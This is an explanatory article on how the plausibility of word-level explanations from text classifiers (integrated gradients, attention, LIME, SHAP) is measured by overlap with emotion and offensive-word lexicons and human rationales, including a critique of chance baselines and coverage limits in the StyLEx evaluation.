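# Measuring the plausibility of text explanations by overlap with lexicons and human rationales

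## Word-level explanations and what is asked of them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "joy" or "offensive", to a piece of text. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, which output a probability for each label but no reason for it. Researchers often add a word-level explanation afterwards, which is a short list of the words in the text that contributed most to the label. Such a list is easy to show to a user and to compare with the words people would have picked. The comparison can use a dictionary of emotional or offensive words, or the words that annotators highlighted in the same text. The meaning of the resulting number depends first on where the list came from.

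A classifier might label the sentence "The football match was dull but the crowd was wonderful" as joy. A person asked to explain that label would probably point to "wonderful", but the classifier's output alone does not show whether it relied on that word.

### From a label to a score for every word

An attribution score is a number for each input word that expresses how much the word is thought to have contributed to the output. One natural choice is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. A network represents each word as a vector of numbers (its embedding), so one can compute how sensitive the joy probability is to each of those numbers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that the gradient can miss an input's contribution. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from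 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though moving x away from 0 is the only thing that raised the output. A classifier that is already very confident can easily be in a similarly flat region.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

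Here F is the probability of joy, i indexes the numbers in the embedded text, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real sentence. Summing over the numbers in a word's vector gives one score for the word. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero vectors. This baseline isn't a valid input to the network, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. The exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 steps, and if the scores don't add up to that difference, the sum needs more steps. BERT, the pretrained language model behind much of the research on this topic, splits some words into pieces. Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, averaged the scores of the pieces to get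 a score for each whole word.

Using attention takes even less extra computation, because the model already calculates attention weights when it makes its prediction. These weights determine how much each word's representation feeds into the next stage of the network. BERT-type classifiers usually make their prediction from a special marker at the start of the text, so the weights from that marker to the words can be read as a ranking of the words' importance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts scores from hate-speech classifiers this way, and in a variant averages the weights from all positions. However, attention weights have no sign, so a high weight on "dull" would not show whether the word pushed the label towards joy or away from it.

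There is also considerable doubt that attention weights track influence at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with gradient scores in recurrent networks, an older design than BERT. The mean rank correlation, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.4 on sentences from movie reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. They also took a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", where "waste" stood out in the attention weights, and constructed a different set of weights that favoured "was". The output stayed at 0.01. In a simpler network that just averages its word vectors, the correlations were much higher, around 0.7 for the review sentences, so the mismatch depends on the architecture. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights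 in trained classifiers and concluded, more mildly, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which summarises the dispute, raises the fair question in its subtitle of why anyone should use attention as explanation when there are methods built for the purpose. Attention is still widely used this way.

Deletion methods need no access to the inside of the model. The simplest approach is to remove one word, run the classifier again, and measure how far the joy probability falls. But if either of two words would be enough for the label, removing just one changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known deletion methods, therefore remove words in combination.

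*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It makes many copies of the text with random sets of words missing (5,000 in one of the paper's timing examples), records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words that remain. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original. A word's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution score. "Wonderful" gets a large positive score if the joy probability is high for copies that keep it and low for copies that lack it, and "dull" may well get a negative one. The linear model treats each word as either present or absent, so the two occurrences of "was" share a score.

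Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put this on a firmer footing with SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all subsets S of the other words:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

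N is the set of all n words, and f(S) is the expected output when only the words in S are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i when the words arrive in random order. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only this one satisfies a few reasonable conditions. One condition is that a word's score must not fall when the model changes to depend more on that word. LIME's usual settings can violate such conditions.

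Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for long texts. The ten-word sentence has only 1,024 subsets, but the IMDB film reviews that Jain and Wallace used average 179 words, and the number of subsets for a text that long has 54 digits. Software therefore approximates the values, either by sampling subsets or, in a version called Kernel SHAP, by running a regression like LIME's with weights chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. A harder problem is that deleting words produces texts nobody would write. "Football was but wonderful" is unlike anything in a classifier's training data, so the classifier's output on it may mean little. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this worry about Shapley-style scores in 2017, and *Towards Transparent AI*, a 2025 survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, still lists the question of how to remove a feature among SHAP's limitations.

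These methods can disagree even on a function simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise in a straight line from zero to 1 and 3 respectively. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point along the line. Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective". So "the words the model found important" is always shorthand for the words that rank high under one particular method. If that ranking differs from human choices, the cause could be the model or the method.

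### From scores to a short list

Few readers want a number for every word, so an explanation usually consists of the k words with the highest attribution scores, called the top-k words. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that nobody can take in hundreds of weighted features, and they capped LIME's explanations at a fixed number of words, K. *StyLEx* (Hayati, Park and colleagues, 2022) set k according to length by keeping the top 30 per cent of words, which gives k = 3 for the sentence about the football match.

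Suppose now that there are two rival explanations of the joy label:

- In explanation A the ranking begins football, crowd, wonderful.
- In explanation B it begins football, match, crowd, and "wonderful" comes fourth.

With k = 3, explanation A includes the word "wonderful" and explanation B does not, even if "wonderful" scored only slightly below "crowd" in B. With k = 4, B would include it too. The cut discards the sizes of the scores and, when the ranking puts positive scores first, the words that counted against the label. Researchers then compare human judgement with something much cruder than what the attribution method computed.

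### Plausibility and faithfulness

Explanation A looks better than explanation B because it includes the one word that plainly expresses joy. But an explanation can look good without being correct about the model, and vice versa. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating these two qualities, and their definitions have become standard.

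Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers estimate it without interviewing anyone by measuring how much the explanation's words overlap with words that people chose. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) treats overlap with human-marked evidence as the natural signal of plausibility. Overlap is a proxy and could differ from plausibility, since a reader might be convinced by an explanation whose words she would not have picked herself.

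Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. If the classifier depended on "match" and hardly at all on "wonderful", then explanation B is more faithful, even if it looks strange. Asking people does not help measure faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Agreement with people still matters, partly because it can expose a model that gets the right answers from the wrong cues. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation for one post featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. The problem was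 not visible in the accuracy figure, but anyone who knew what the two topics were about could see it from the list of words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which models that classify arguments tend to rely on the vocabulary of particular topics and miss the general structure of an argument. Comparison with human-marked reasons can uncover this, but only to the extent that the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

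The other reason is that people will not act on a prediction they do not trust, and they judge it partly by whether the stated grounds make sense to them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees that a flu diagnosis rests on "sneeze" and "headache" and can then decide whether to accept it. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), a study of classifiers for medical reports, calls plausibility especially important in medicine. For this purpose, agreement with people is nearly the goal itself, which calls for some caution because a user can accept a reason that had nothing to do with the prediction.

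### Lexicons and human rationales

"Agreement with people" can mean agreement with a lexicon or with human rationales. A lexicon is a fixed list of words, each labelled out of context with an emotion, with a sentiment or as offensive. An annotator who labels "football" for such a list is thinking about football in general. A human rationale is the set of words in a particular text that an annotator marked as the reason for the text's label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets with such markings, describes rationales as snippets that support an output, and adds that a rationale should be sufficient for the label but need not contain all the evidence. Hayati and colleagues (2021) stressed the same contrast when they built their collection of highlighted texts, noting that earlier word lists grew out of seed words and thesauri, whereas their own annotators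 saw the full text.

For the sentence about the match, let the joy lexicon be {football, wonderful} and the human rationale {crowd, wonderful}. In the *StyLEx* experiments, Hayati and colleagues list "football" among the important words from integrated gradients that also appear in a real joy lexicon. The entry is reasonable out of context, since many people enjoy football. But in this sentence the football was dull and the crowd was wonderful, so an annotator skips "football" and marks "crowd", a word hardly anyone would put in a joy lexicon.

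| Word | In the joy lexicon | In the human rationale | Rank in explanation A | Rank in explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| football | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| match | no | no | below 3 | 2 |
| crowd | no | yes | 2 | 3 |
| wonderful | yes | yes | 3 | 4 |

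## Scoring an explanation against a lexicon

The easiest way to measure an explanation's agreement with people is to look up its top-k words in an existing lexicon. Nobody has to read the texts, so a short program can score thousands of explanations in seconds. All the human judgement in the score comes from the people who labelled the lexicon, usually years earlier and for some other purpose, so the score's meaning depends a good deal on the question they answered.

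### How people label a lexicon

*Hell Hath No Fury?* (Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson, 2021) describes the NRC Emotion Lexicon as one of the most commonly used emotion lexicons. Saif Mohammad and Peter Turney built it at the National Research Council of Canada. According to the council's *Accessing the NRC Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, version 0.92 has 14,182 words. Each word is labeled yes or no for eight emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation) and for positive and negative sentiment. Zad and colleagues counted 4,463 words with at least one of the eight emotions, which leaves 9,719 with none.

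Hayati and colleagues, whose *StyLEx* experiments are the main example of this kind of scoring, call their dictionaries "expert-curated". This is misleading for the NRC lexicon, because experts designed the questions but the labels came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks.

Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, describe how they labelled the first 10,170 entries. Each entry was a word or two-word phrase in one particular sense. They asked five workers to label each entry and paid each worker four cents per entry. Workers first chose which of four words was closest in meaning to the target. For "startle", the options were "automobile", "shake", "honesty" and "entertain". The right answer indicated the intended sense, and anyone clicking at random would miss it three times in four. Workers then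 rated, on a four-step scale, how positive and how negative the word was and how strongly it was associated with each of the eight emotions.

Mohammad and Turney threw out answers that came with a wrong choice on the meaning question. They also removed workers who got more than a third of those questions wrong, and 111 workers whose answers differed too much from the majority's. That left 8,883 entries with at least three usable sets of answers. They counted "no" and "weak" association as a no and "moderate" and "strong" as a yes, then took a majority vote.

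The workers judged which emotions a word is associated with, not what it made them feel, and they saw the word outside any sentence. In a pilot with about 2,100 entries, Mohammad and Turney asked some workers whether a word "evokes" an emotion and others whether it is "associated" with one. All five workers agreed 55.8 per cent of the time when asked about "evokes" and 61.0 per cent when asked about "associated", so Mohammad and Turney kept "associated". They suspect that "evokes" brings in personal experience, whereas "associated" draws out what is widely accepted. The resulting list is broad. Mohammad and Turney (2011) stress on the lexicon's home page, *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, that it covers words that connote an emotion as well as words that name one, which is how sports can end up in a list of joy words.

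The workers' agreement was modest. All five gave the same yes-or-no answer for 61 per cent of word–emotion pairs in the full set, but most pairs are a "no", so much agreement would arise by chance. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa averaged 0.29 for the emotions (0.36 for joy and 0.14 for anticipation) and 0.54 for positive and negative sentiment. Mohammad and Turney attribute the low values partly to the missing context and warn that kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other.

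Version 0.92 came out of a larger round of the same work. *From Once Upon a Time to Happily Ever After* (2013) used it to track emotions in novels and fairy tales. The paper reports that the words came from the 1911 *Roget's Thesaurus* and that all five workers agreed in 74.4 per cent of cases. The lexicon has about 24,200 word–sense pairs, which its makers merged into a list of about 14,200 words. This undoes some of their work in separating senses, because a program that looks up a word gets one set of labels for all its meanings.

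For offensive language, Hayati and colleagues used a list of 1,383 terms, without scores or categories, from Luis von Ahn's research group at Carnegie Mellon University. The *bad_words* documentation (2019) for offensiveR, a software package that redistributes the list, warns that it includes many words most people don't find offensive. Lists of this kind also miss a lot of offensive language, such as new slang, misspellings and swear words with symbols in place of letters, as Sood, Antin and Churchill point out in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*.

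VADER and LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) also come up often in this area. VADER is a sentiment analyser that adds up the positive and negative values of the words it recognises and adjusts the total by rules. LIWC is a text-analysis program with its own lexicon. In the version that Zad and colleagues describe, the lexicon has 2,300 entries in 73 categories, including anger, anxiety and sadness.

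### Errors in the labels

Zad and colleagues went through the NRC labels and found three kinds of problem, whose frequency they estimated but did not count. Many entries are wrong because the lexicon does not record parts of speech. "Console" has the label sadness, which suits the verb but not the noun, a small table. They guess that this affects several thousand entries, "about a third" of the words that have an emotion, although a third of those 4,463 words is only about 1,500. Other labels fit only in certain contexts, such as "fee" for anger or "baby" for joy, and "abundance" has both joy and disgust. They estimate that there are at least 600 of these. The remaining labels look like plain mistakes or prejudices, for example "architecture" for trust, "mosque" for anger and "lesbian" for disgust and sadness. They estimate that there are at least a few hundred of these.

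They then tried to correct the lexicon. They paired each word that had an emotion with every part of speech it can take, which gave 6,166 pairs, and two of the researchers checked every pair by hand. They found that 3,686 pairs have an emotion and 2,480 have none. With the corrected lexicon, an existing emotion detector's F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on fairy tales rose from 0.435 to 0.484. The gain is small and was measured on a single collection of old-fashioned texts.

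Some of the alleged errors are debatable. Zad and colleagues' list of simple errors includes "anaconda" for disgust and fear, "crypt" for fear and sadness, and "ambulance" for fear and trust. A worker asked what "anaconda" goes with could reasonably answer "fear". The word does not name fear, and most sentences about anacondas may not express any, but Mohammad and Turney set out to record associations. So part of the disagreement is about what an emotion lexicon should contain. For scoring explanations, the stricter standard of Zad and colleagues seems better, since the question is whether a word helped to express an emotion in a given text. No one disputes that the lexicon has some errors. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment* (2020), a guide to using such lexicons, tells users to expect a few clearly wrong entries and some inappropriate biases.

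### From look-ups to a percentage

Hayati and colleagues compared two sources of important words. One was integrated gradients, applied to an ordinary BERT classifier. The other was StyLEx, a BERT-based model that they had trained to predict which words people would highlight as well as the label of the text. The two sets of words therefore come from two different models, and the comparison does not pit two explanations of one model against each other. The scoring went as follows for each style, "style" being their word for emotions, sentiment and offensiveness alike:

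1. Take the texts that have the style, for example the tweets labelled as expressing fear.
2. Rank the words of each text by their scores and keep the top 30 per cent.
3. Check whether at least one of these words is in the lexicon for that style.
4. Average the answers over the texts.

The lexicon hit rate is the share of texts in which at least one top-k word is in the lexicon. Hayati and colleagues left out politeness, which the rest of the experiments covered, because they could not find a public lexicon for it.

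The published description can be read in other ways. In one place Hayati and colleagues say that they computed how many of the top 30 per cent of words appear in the dictionaries, which would be a share of words rather than a share of texts. If one of a text's six top words is in the lexicon, the text counts as a full hit, but only 17 per cent of the words match. They also write that they averaged over "all training samples", which could include texts without the style. The four steps above fit the figures much better than either of these readings. StyLEx scored 80.43 on fear. As a share of words, that would require roughly five out of every six top words to be fear words. A hit rate taken over all 6,838 training tweets could not exceed 18 per cent, because only 18 per cent of them express fear.

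Three measures are possible, and for a single text they are easy to write down. Let T be the k top words and L the m words of the text that are in the lexicon:

$$\text{hit}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |T\cap L|\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap L|}{k}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap L|}{m}$$

Precision is the share of the explanation's words that are in the lexicon. Recall is the share of the text's lexicon words that the explanation includes. Both can be averaged over texts, as hits can.

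In the sentence about the football match, m = 2 because the joy lexicon contains "football" and "wonderful". Explanation A (football, crowd, wonderful) and explanation B (football, match, crowd) both count as hits because they include "football", even though B leaves out "wonderful". A has higher precision than B (2/3 versus 1/3) and higher recall (1 versus 1/2).

If a text has one lexicon word and the explanation has six words, precision cannot exceed 1/6, however good the explanation is. Hits and recall favor longer explanations, because adding words can raise these scores but never lower them. A fair comparison has to hold the explanation length k fixed, or at least the proportion of words kept.

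If the reference is also a ranking, one can cut both lists at k words, which makes precision and recall equal. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) used an overlap rate of this sort on movie reviews and other texts. It had GPT-4, a large language model, rate each word's contribution to the label, then compared the top-rated words with those of several attribution methods. Shapley values and LIME overlapped substantially with GPT-4's top words at every k. This approach avoids the out-of-context labels of a lexicon, because GPT-4 was given the text and its label, but the reference then consists of another model's ratings.

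A lexicon can also be used to compare two words by their labels. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) masked the emotion words in 33,679 Reddit posts and had language models fill them in. They broke down both the model's word and the writer's word into the eight emotions and two sentiments, so that a near-synonym could earn partial credit where exact-match scoring would give none. One could compare a top-k word with a text's label in a similar way, but the comparison would rely on all the lexicon's labels, including the doubtful ones.

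### Results, and the topic words behind them

In 2022 StyLEx had a higher hit rate than integrated gradients for every style that had a lexicon. Its average hit rate across the styles was 56.70 per cent, against 37.01 for integrated gradients. The gap was widest for fear, at 80.43 against 15.78 per cent, and narrowest for offensiveness, at 89.99 against 87.67. Hayati and colleagues took this as evidence that StyLEx's explanations are closer to human judgement.

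They also printed examples of the words that earned these hits, three for each style and method, chosen by their average scores. Some are what one would hope for. Both methods found "happy" and "love" for joy, and "fear" and "anxiety" for fear. The words that only integrated gradients found are odder:

| Style | Found by integrated gradients only | Found by StyLEx only |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | deserve, endure, football | associate, develop, instruct |
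| Joy | deal, independence, football | faith, sing, succeed |
| Disgust | congress, finally, sentence | dismal, frowning, animosity |
| Anger | belt, campaigning, destroying | frowning, scare, lose |
| Sadness | funeral, bloody, case | bad, offended, leave |

Every word in the table is in the lexicon for its style, so "congress" counts for disgust as much as "dismal" does. Three of the entries, "belt", "case" and "bloody", are also on Zad and colleagues' list of words whose labels are wrong for at least one part of speech. "Awful", which both methods found for anger and disgust, is on that list too, but only as an adverb, as in "awful nice", so the credit is fair in a tweet about something awful. StyLEx's column also has questionable entries, since hardly anyone would call "associate" or "instruct" positive. Three examples per style are too few to show how common such problems are, and "case",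 "sentence" and "destroying" each occurred only once in the test data.

Still, the examples expose a weakness in the measure, which can reward a classifier for relying on topic. Suppose a classifier has learned to predict disgust from "congress" because the people who mentioned congress in its training tweets were usually complaining. An annotator reading a new tweet would notice if "congress" were only the subject of the sentence, but the word's lexicon entry is the same either way. The lexicon may even add to the problem, since the workers who linked "congress" with disgust probably had the same politics in mind as the people who wrote the tweets. The lexicon and the classifier then match because both reflect a common attitude to a topic.

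*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) checks more systematically how often lexicon words appear where there is no emotion. It contains 192 short stories that convey a strong emotion through the situation alone, without naming it, and 192 neutral stories with the same characters and settings. In one pair, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, and in the neutral version he looks over the fund and finds that it has grown. NRC emotion words made up 6.0 per cent of the words in the emotional stories and 7.1 per cent in the neutral ones. The figure for the emotional stories is low partly because Keeman had screened them against the lexicon. The neutral figure is more informative because it shows that about one word in fourteen has an emotion label even in prose designed to be unemotional.

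VADER did no better on these stories. The words it rated as strongly positive or negative included "hand" (40 occurrences), "block" and "clean", and none of them named an emotion. Its typical score was slightly positive for the stories about rage and clearly negative for those about amazement. If explanations were scored against VADER's lexicon, one that picked out "hand" would get credit for identifying a sentiment word.

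### What random words would score

If lexicon words are scattered through ordinary prose, an explanation can hit one by luck. The probability is easy to work out. Suppose that a text has n words, of which m are in the lexicon, and that one draws k of the n words at random. There are C(n, k) equally likely draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A draw misses the lexicon entirely if all k words come from the n − m words outside it, and there are C(n − m, k) such draws. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

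$$P(\text{hit}) = 1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For the sentence about the football match, n = 10, m = 2 and k = 3. Of the 120 possible draws, 56 contain neither "football" nor "wonderful". An explainer that picked words at random would therefore have a chance of 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent, of scoring a hit, as A and B both did.

High scores on the other measures are harder to get by chance. A random draw has an expected precision of m/n, here 0.20, and an expected recall of k/n, here 0.30. A's precision of 0.67 is more than three times the chance level, and B's 0.33 is less than twice. Only 8 of the 120 possible draws (7 per cent) include both lexicon words, as A does, but the hit rate does not distinguish A from B.

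For longer texts, the chance level depends on how many lexicon words there are and how many words the explanation keeps. For a text of 20 words it comes out as follows:

| Lexicon words in the text | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 52% | 76% |
| 3 | 40% | 68% | 89% |

The middle column corresponds to keeping 30 per cent of the words, as Hayati and colleagues did. With one lexicon word in the text, the chance of a hit is k/n. The chance rises quickly with more lexicon words, so a hit rate of 50 per cent might be well above chance for one lexicon and no better than chance for another that lists more of the same texts' words. The chance level of a whole dataset is the average of P(hit) over its texts. Computing it requires only the length of each text and the number of lexicon words in it, without a model or new annotation.

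Uniformly random words are also a rather weak baseline. The formula counts each occurrence of "was" and "the" as a separate word, though both appear twice. Drawing from the eight distinct words instead raises the chance of a hit to 64 per cent. Leaving out the grammatical words and drawing from "football", "match", "dull", "crowd" and "wonderful" raises it to 90 per cent, so an attribution method that had learned only to skip words like "the" and "but" would produce a hit nine times in ten. Random content words would be a better baseline for showing that a method finds words of joy in particular.

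Chance also affects comparisons that involve no lexicon. *PLEX* (2025) introduced an explanation method and measured how far its top words agreed with LIME's on an emotion task. The two methods shared the top word nearly 80 per cent of the time, 55 per cent of the top two words and about 50 per cent of the top three. Beyond that, the overlap rose steadily with k, the number of top words compared, which *PLEX* interprets as the methods converging on a broader set of important words. Some of that rise is expected by chance, because two random lists of k words from a text of n words share k/n of their entries on average and are identical once k reaches n. The agreement on the top word is much stronger evidence that the methods are similar, because random choices would match only one time in n.

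Some researchers in this area have included a random baseline. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) includes random explanations in its table on how well explanation scores predict a classifier's confidence. On IMDB film reviews, the average error was 0.130 with random explanations and 0.077 with LIME applied to a transformer. On a set of tweets, the errors were 0.092 and 0.084, so the baseline shows that LIME's advantage there may be noise.

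### Fear words below the chance level

Hayati and colleagues report no random baseline for their lexicon comparison. The published figures are nevertheless enough to put a floor under it. StyLEx hit the fear lexicon in 80.43 per cent of the fear tweets, so at least that share of them must contain a fear word. In each of those tweets, a random 30 per cent of the words would include a given fear word with probability 0.30, and would do better if there were more than one. Random words should therefore score at least

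$$0.30 \times 0.80 \approx 0.24$$

on fear. Integrated gradients scored 15.78 per cent. If the typical tweet had 20 words and two of them were fear words, chance would be about 0.52 × 0.80, or 42 per cent, and the shortfall would be much larger. The sample is too big for this to be bad luck: 18 per cent of 6,838 tweets is about 1,200, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point.

The calculation assumes that both methods were tested on the same tweets with the same lexicon, and that the explanations kept 30 per cent of each tweet. The last assumption is doubtful. For an earlier test, Hayati and colleagues set k to 30 per cent of the average sentence length in the dataset. They say that the lexicon comparison used the same set-up, but they also describe taking the top 30 per cent "from each sentence". With a fixed k, an explanation covers less than 30 per cent of a long tweet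 and more than 30 per cent of a short one. Long tweets are more likely to contain a fear word, so a fixed k would lower the floor.

Integrated gradients did worse than chance even if tweets with a fear word are longer than other fear tweets. Tweets with a fear word are at least 80 per cent of the fear tweets, so their average length can be at most 1/0.80, or 1.25, times the average for all fear tweets, and only if the remaining tweets had no words at all. Even then, k would be about 24 per cent of the average length of tweets with a fear word, and random words would score about 0.24 × 0.80, or 19 per cent. This conclusion assumes that fear tweets are about as long as the others in the dataset, and it ignores rounding and the occasional tweet with fewer than k words.

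The same reasoning is less damaging elsewhere. For offensiveness, the floor is 27 per cent and integrated gradients scored 87.67. In a 20-word tweet with k = 6, random words would reach that level only if about five of the 20 were on the offensive list, which seems unlikely even for a list as loose as von Ahn's. Both methods probably beat chance by a wide margin, but the two-point difference between them is little evidence of which is better. The average over styles is less clear. Integrated gradients achieved 37.01, well above the floor of 17 per cent, but the floor is only the minimum chance level. If the texts typically had three lexicon words each, chance would be near 39 per cent, and the average would be no better than random choice. We would need the counts of lexicon words per text to know.

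The below-chance score on fear needs explaining. Hayati and colleagues observe that gradient methods often rely on content words and miss style words. But a preference for nouns, verbs and adjectives can't be the cause, because nearly all fear words are of those kinds and the preference would raise the hit rate. Something must have pushed the fear words down the ranking. The classifier might have detected fear mainly from other features of the tweets. Or integrated gradients might have given many fear words negative scores, which would put them at the bottom of a list that starts with the largest positive ones. The program might also have matched words to the lexicon incorrectly, for instance by looking up BERT's word pieces for one method and whole words for the other. Printing the signed score of every fear word in the 1,200 or so tweets would do much to distinguish these explanations.

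## How a lexicon from another domain distorts the score

Hayati and colleagues acknowledge that their lexicons may come from a different domain than their texts, but they still consider the comparison useful. A domain is a kind of text with its own vocabulary and usage, such as tweets, film reviews or company accounts. A mismatch can lower an explanation's hit rate when the lexicon lacks words that people in the domain use, or inflate it when a listed word means something else there. Anyone with the texts and the lexicon can calculate a limit on the loss from missing words. The inflation is harder to detect because the false matches are counted as hits.

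### Missing words, changed meanings and unnamed feelings

In the tweet "absolutley buzzin after that match #scenes", an annotator who knows football slang would mark "buzzin" and probably "#scenes". A list of joy words taken from a thesaurus is unlikely to contain either, so an explanation that picks exactly these words would probably score zero. Some of this loss comes from spelling. A program can strip the hash sign and change "buzzin" to "buzzing", but that helps only if the list has "buzzing" under joy. Standard words can be missing too. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "quiet", which is praise for a fridge but might not be in a general lexicon.

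Their main concern is words that a lexicon includes but with the wrong sentiment for the domain. They started from a general lexicon of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words and looked for entries whose sentiment flips in reviews of appliances and in tweets about films. "Crush" is negative in the lexicon, but it is positive when a reviewer says a blender crushes ice. "Cold" and "frozen" are positive in reviews of fridges. In the film tweets, people called a film "insanely brilliant" or wanted to watch it "so bad".

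Such words wrongly raise some scores and lower others. In the invented complaint "Keeps the milk cold but the door fell off", "cold" refers to the one thing the buyer liked, but an explanation of the negative label that picks "cold" still matches a list of negative words. In the tweet about wanting to watch a film so bad, "bad" conveys enthusiasm, but an explanation of the positive label that picks "bad" doesn't match a list of positive words.

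Sometimes no word names the feeling. "Sixty pounds for a nil-nil draw, just what I needed" is a complaint, but the irony is in the whole sentence. The short stories in *AIPsy-Affect* convey emotion through the situation. In one about a stolen college fund, the father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again, and the reader understands that he is furious. NRC words are no more common in these stories than in their neutral versions, and they hardly distinguish the eight target emotions either. Six of the lexicon's eight emotion categories showed no significant difference between stories with different target emotions, and the other two showed a weak one. Since Keeman had screened the stories against the lexicon, the result shows that people can write about strong emotion without naming it, but not how often they do.

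The hit rate may not be lower for texts of this kind. An 82-word story still contains roughly five words with an NRC emotion label, and an explanation can score a hit by selecting one whose label happens to be correct.

Social-media posts labelled by their own writers give a rough idea of how common these problems are outside constructed stories. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) covers 332 posts with a hashtag for joy or for a negative emotion. Of these, 231 contained at least one strongly positive or strongly negative word. In 62 of the 231 (26.8 per cent), all the strong words pointed the opposite way from the hashtag. That leaves 169 posts, 51 per cent of the total, with at least one strong word that matched the hashtag. If explanations of these posts were scored against a list of strong words, no method could get above 51 per cent, so a hit rate of 50 per cent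 can be a nearly perfect result. The sample is small, and a lexicon that also had milder words would cover more of it.

### Do rare words lower the score?

Hayati and colleagues found lower hit rates for emotions than for offensiveness. They blame rare words in the emotion lexicon, such as "aberration" and "meritorious", which hardly anyone uses in tweets. But such words don't explain a lower hit rate.

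A hit rate is a percentage of texts, so adding lexicon words that don't occur in those texts doesn't change it. Suppose we add "meritorious" to the joy lexicon for the football sentence, making it {football, wonderful, meritorious}. Explanations A (football, crowd, wonderful) and B (football, match, crowd) are both still hits. Their precision and recall don't change either, because both measures count only lexicon words that occur in the text. Adding ten thousand such words would have the same result. Only the share of lexicon entries that appear in an explanation would fall. For A, adding "meritorious" lowers it from two out of two to two out of three. Rare entries would greatly affect that share, but Hayati and colleagues report percentages of texts instead.

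The paper's own results also count against the explanation that rare lexicon entries lower the scores. StyLEx scored 80.43 per cent on fear, and the fear words come from the same NRC lexicon as the joy and disgust words. Its average is 56.70 per cent, so its scores on the styles other than fear and offensiveness must average below 50. If rare entries were the problem, fear would probably score low too.

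A better version of the argument is that the lexicon's makers may have included formal words in place of colloquial ones, so that many tweets contain no listed word. Only the missing colloquial words, not the rare formal ones, would then distort the score. This is testable because it implies a limit on every method's score.

### The coverage ceiling

The coverage ceiling is the share of texts that contain at least one lexicon word. An explanation consists of words from the text, so it can't include a lexicon word if the text has none. The hit rate therefore can't exceed the ceiling, however good the explanations are and however many words they keep. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same share for Reddit comments, calls it lexicon coverage, and uses it to estimate how much each emotion depends on explicit vocabulary.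 The ceiling can be computed in a few lines of code, but the program must match words in the same way as it does for the hit rate.

Even when nobody has published the ceiling, the best published score is a lower bound on it:

$$C \ \ge\ \max_j H_j$$

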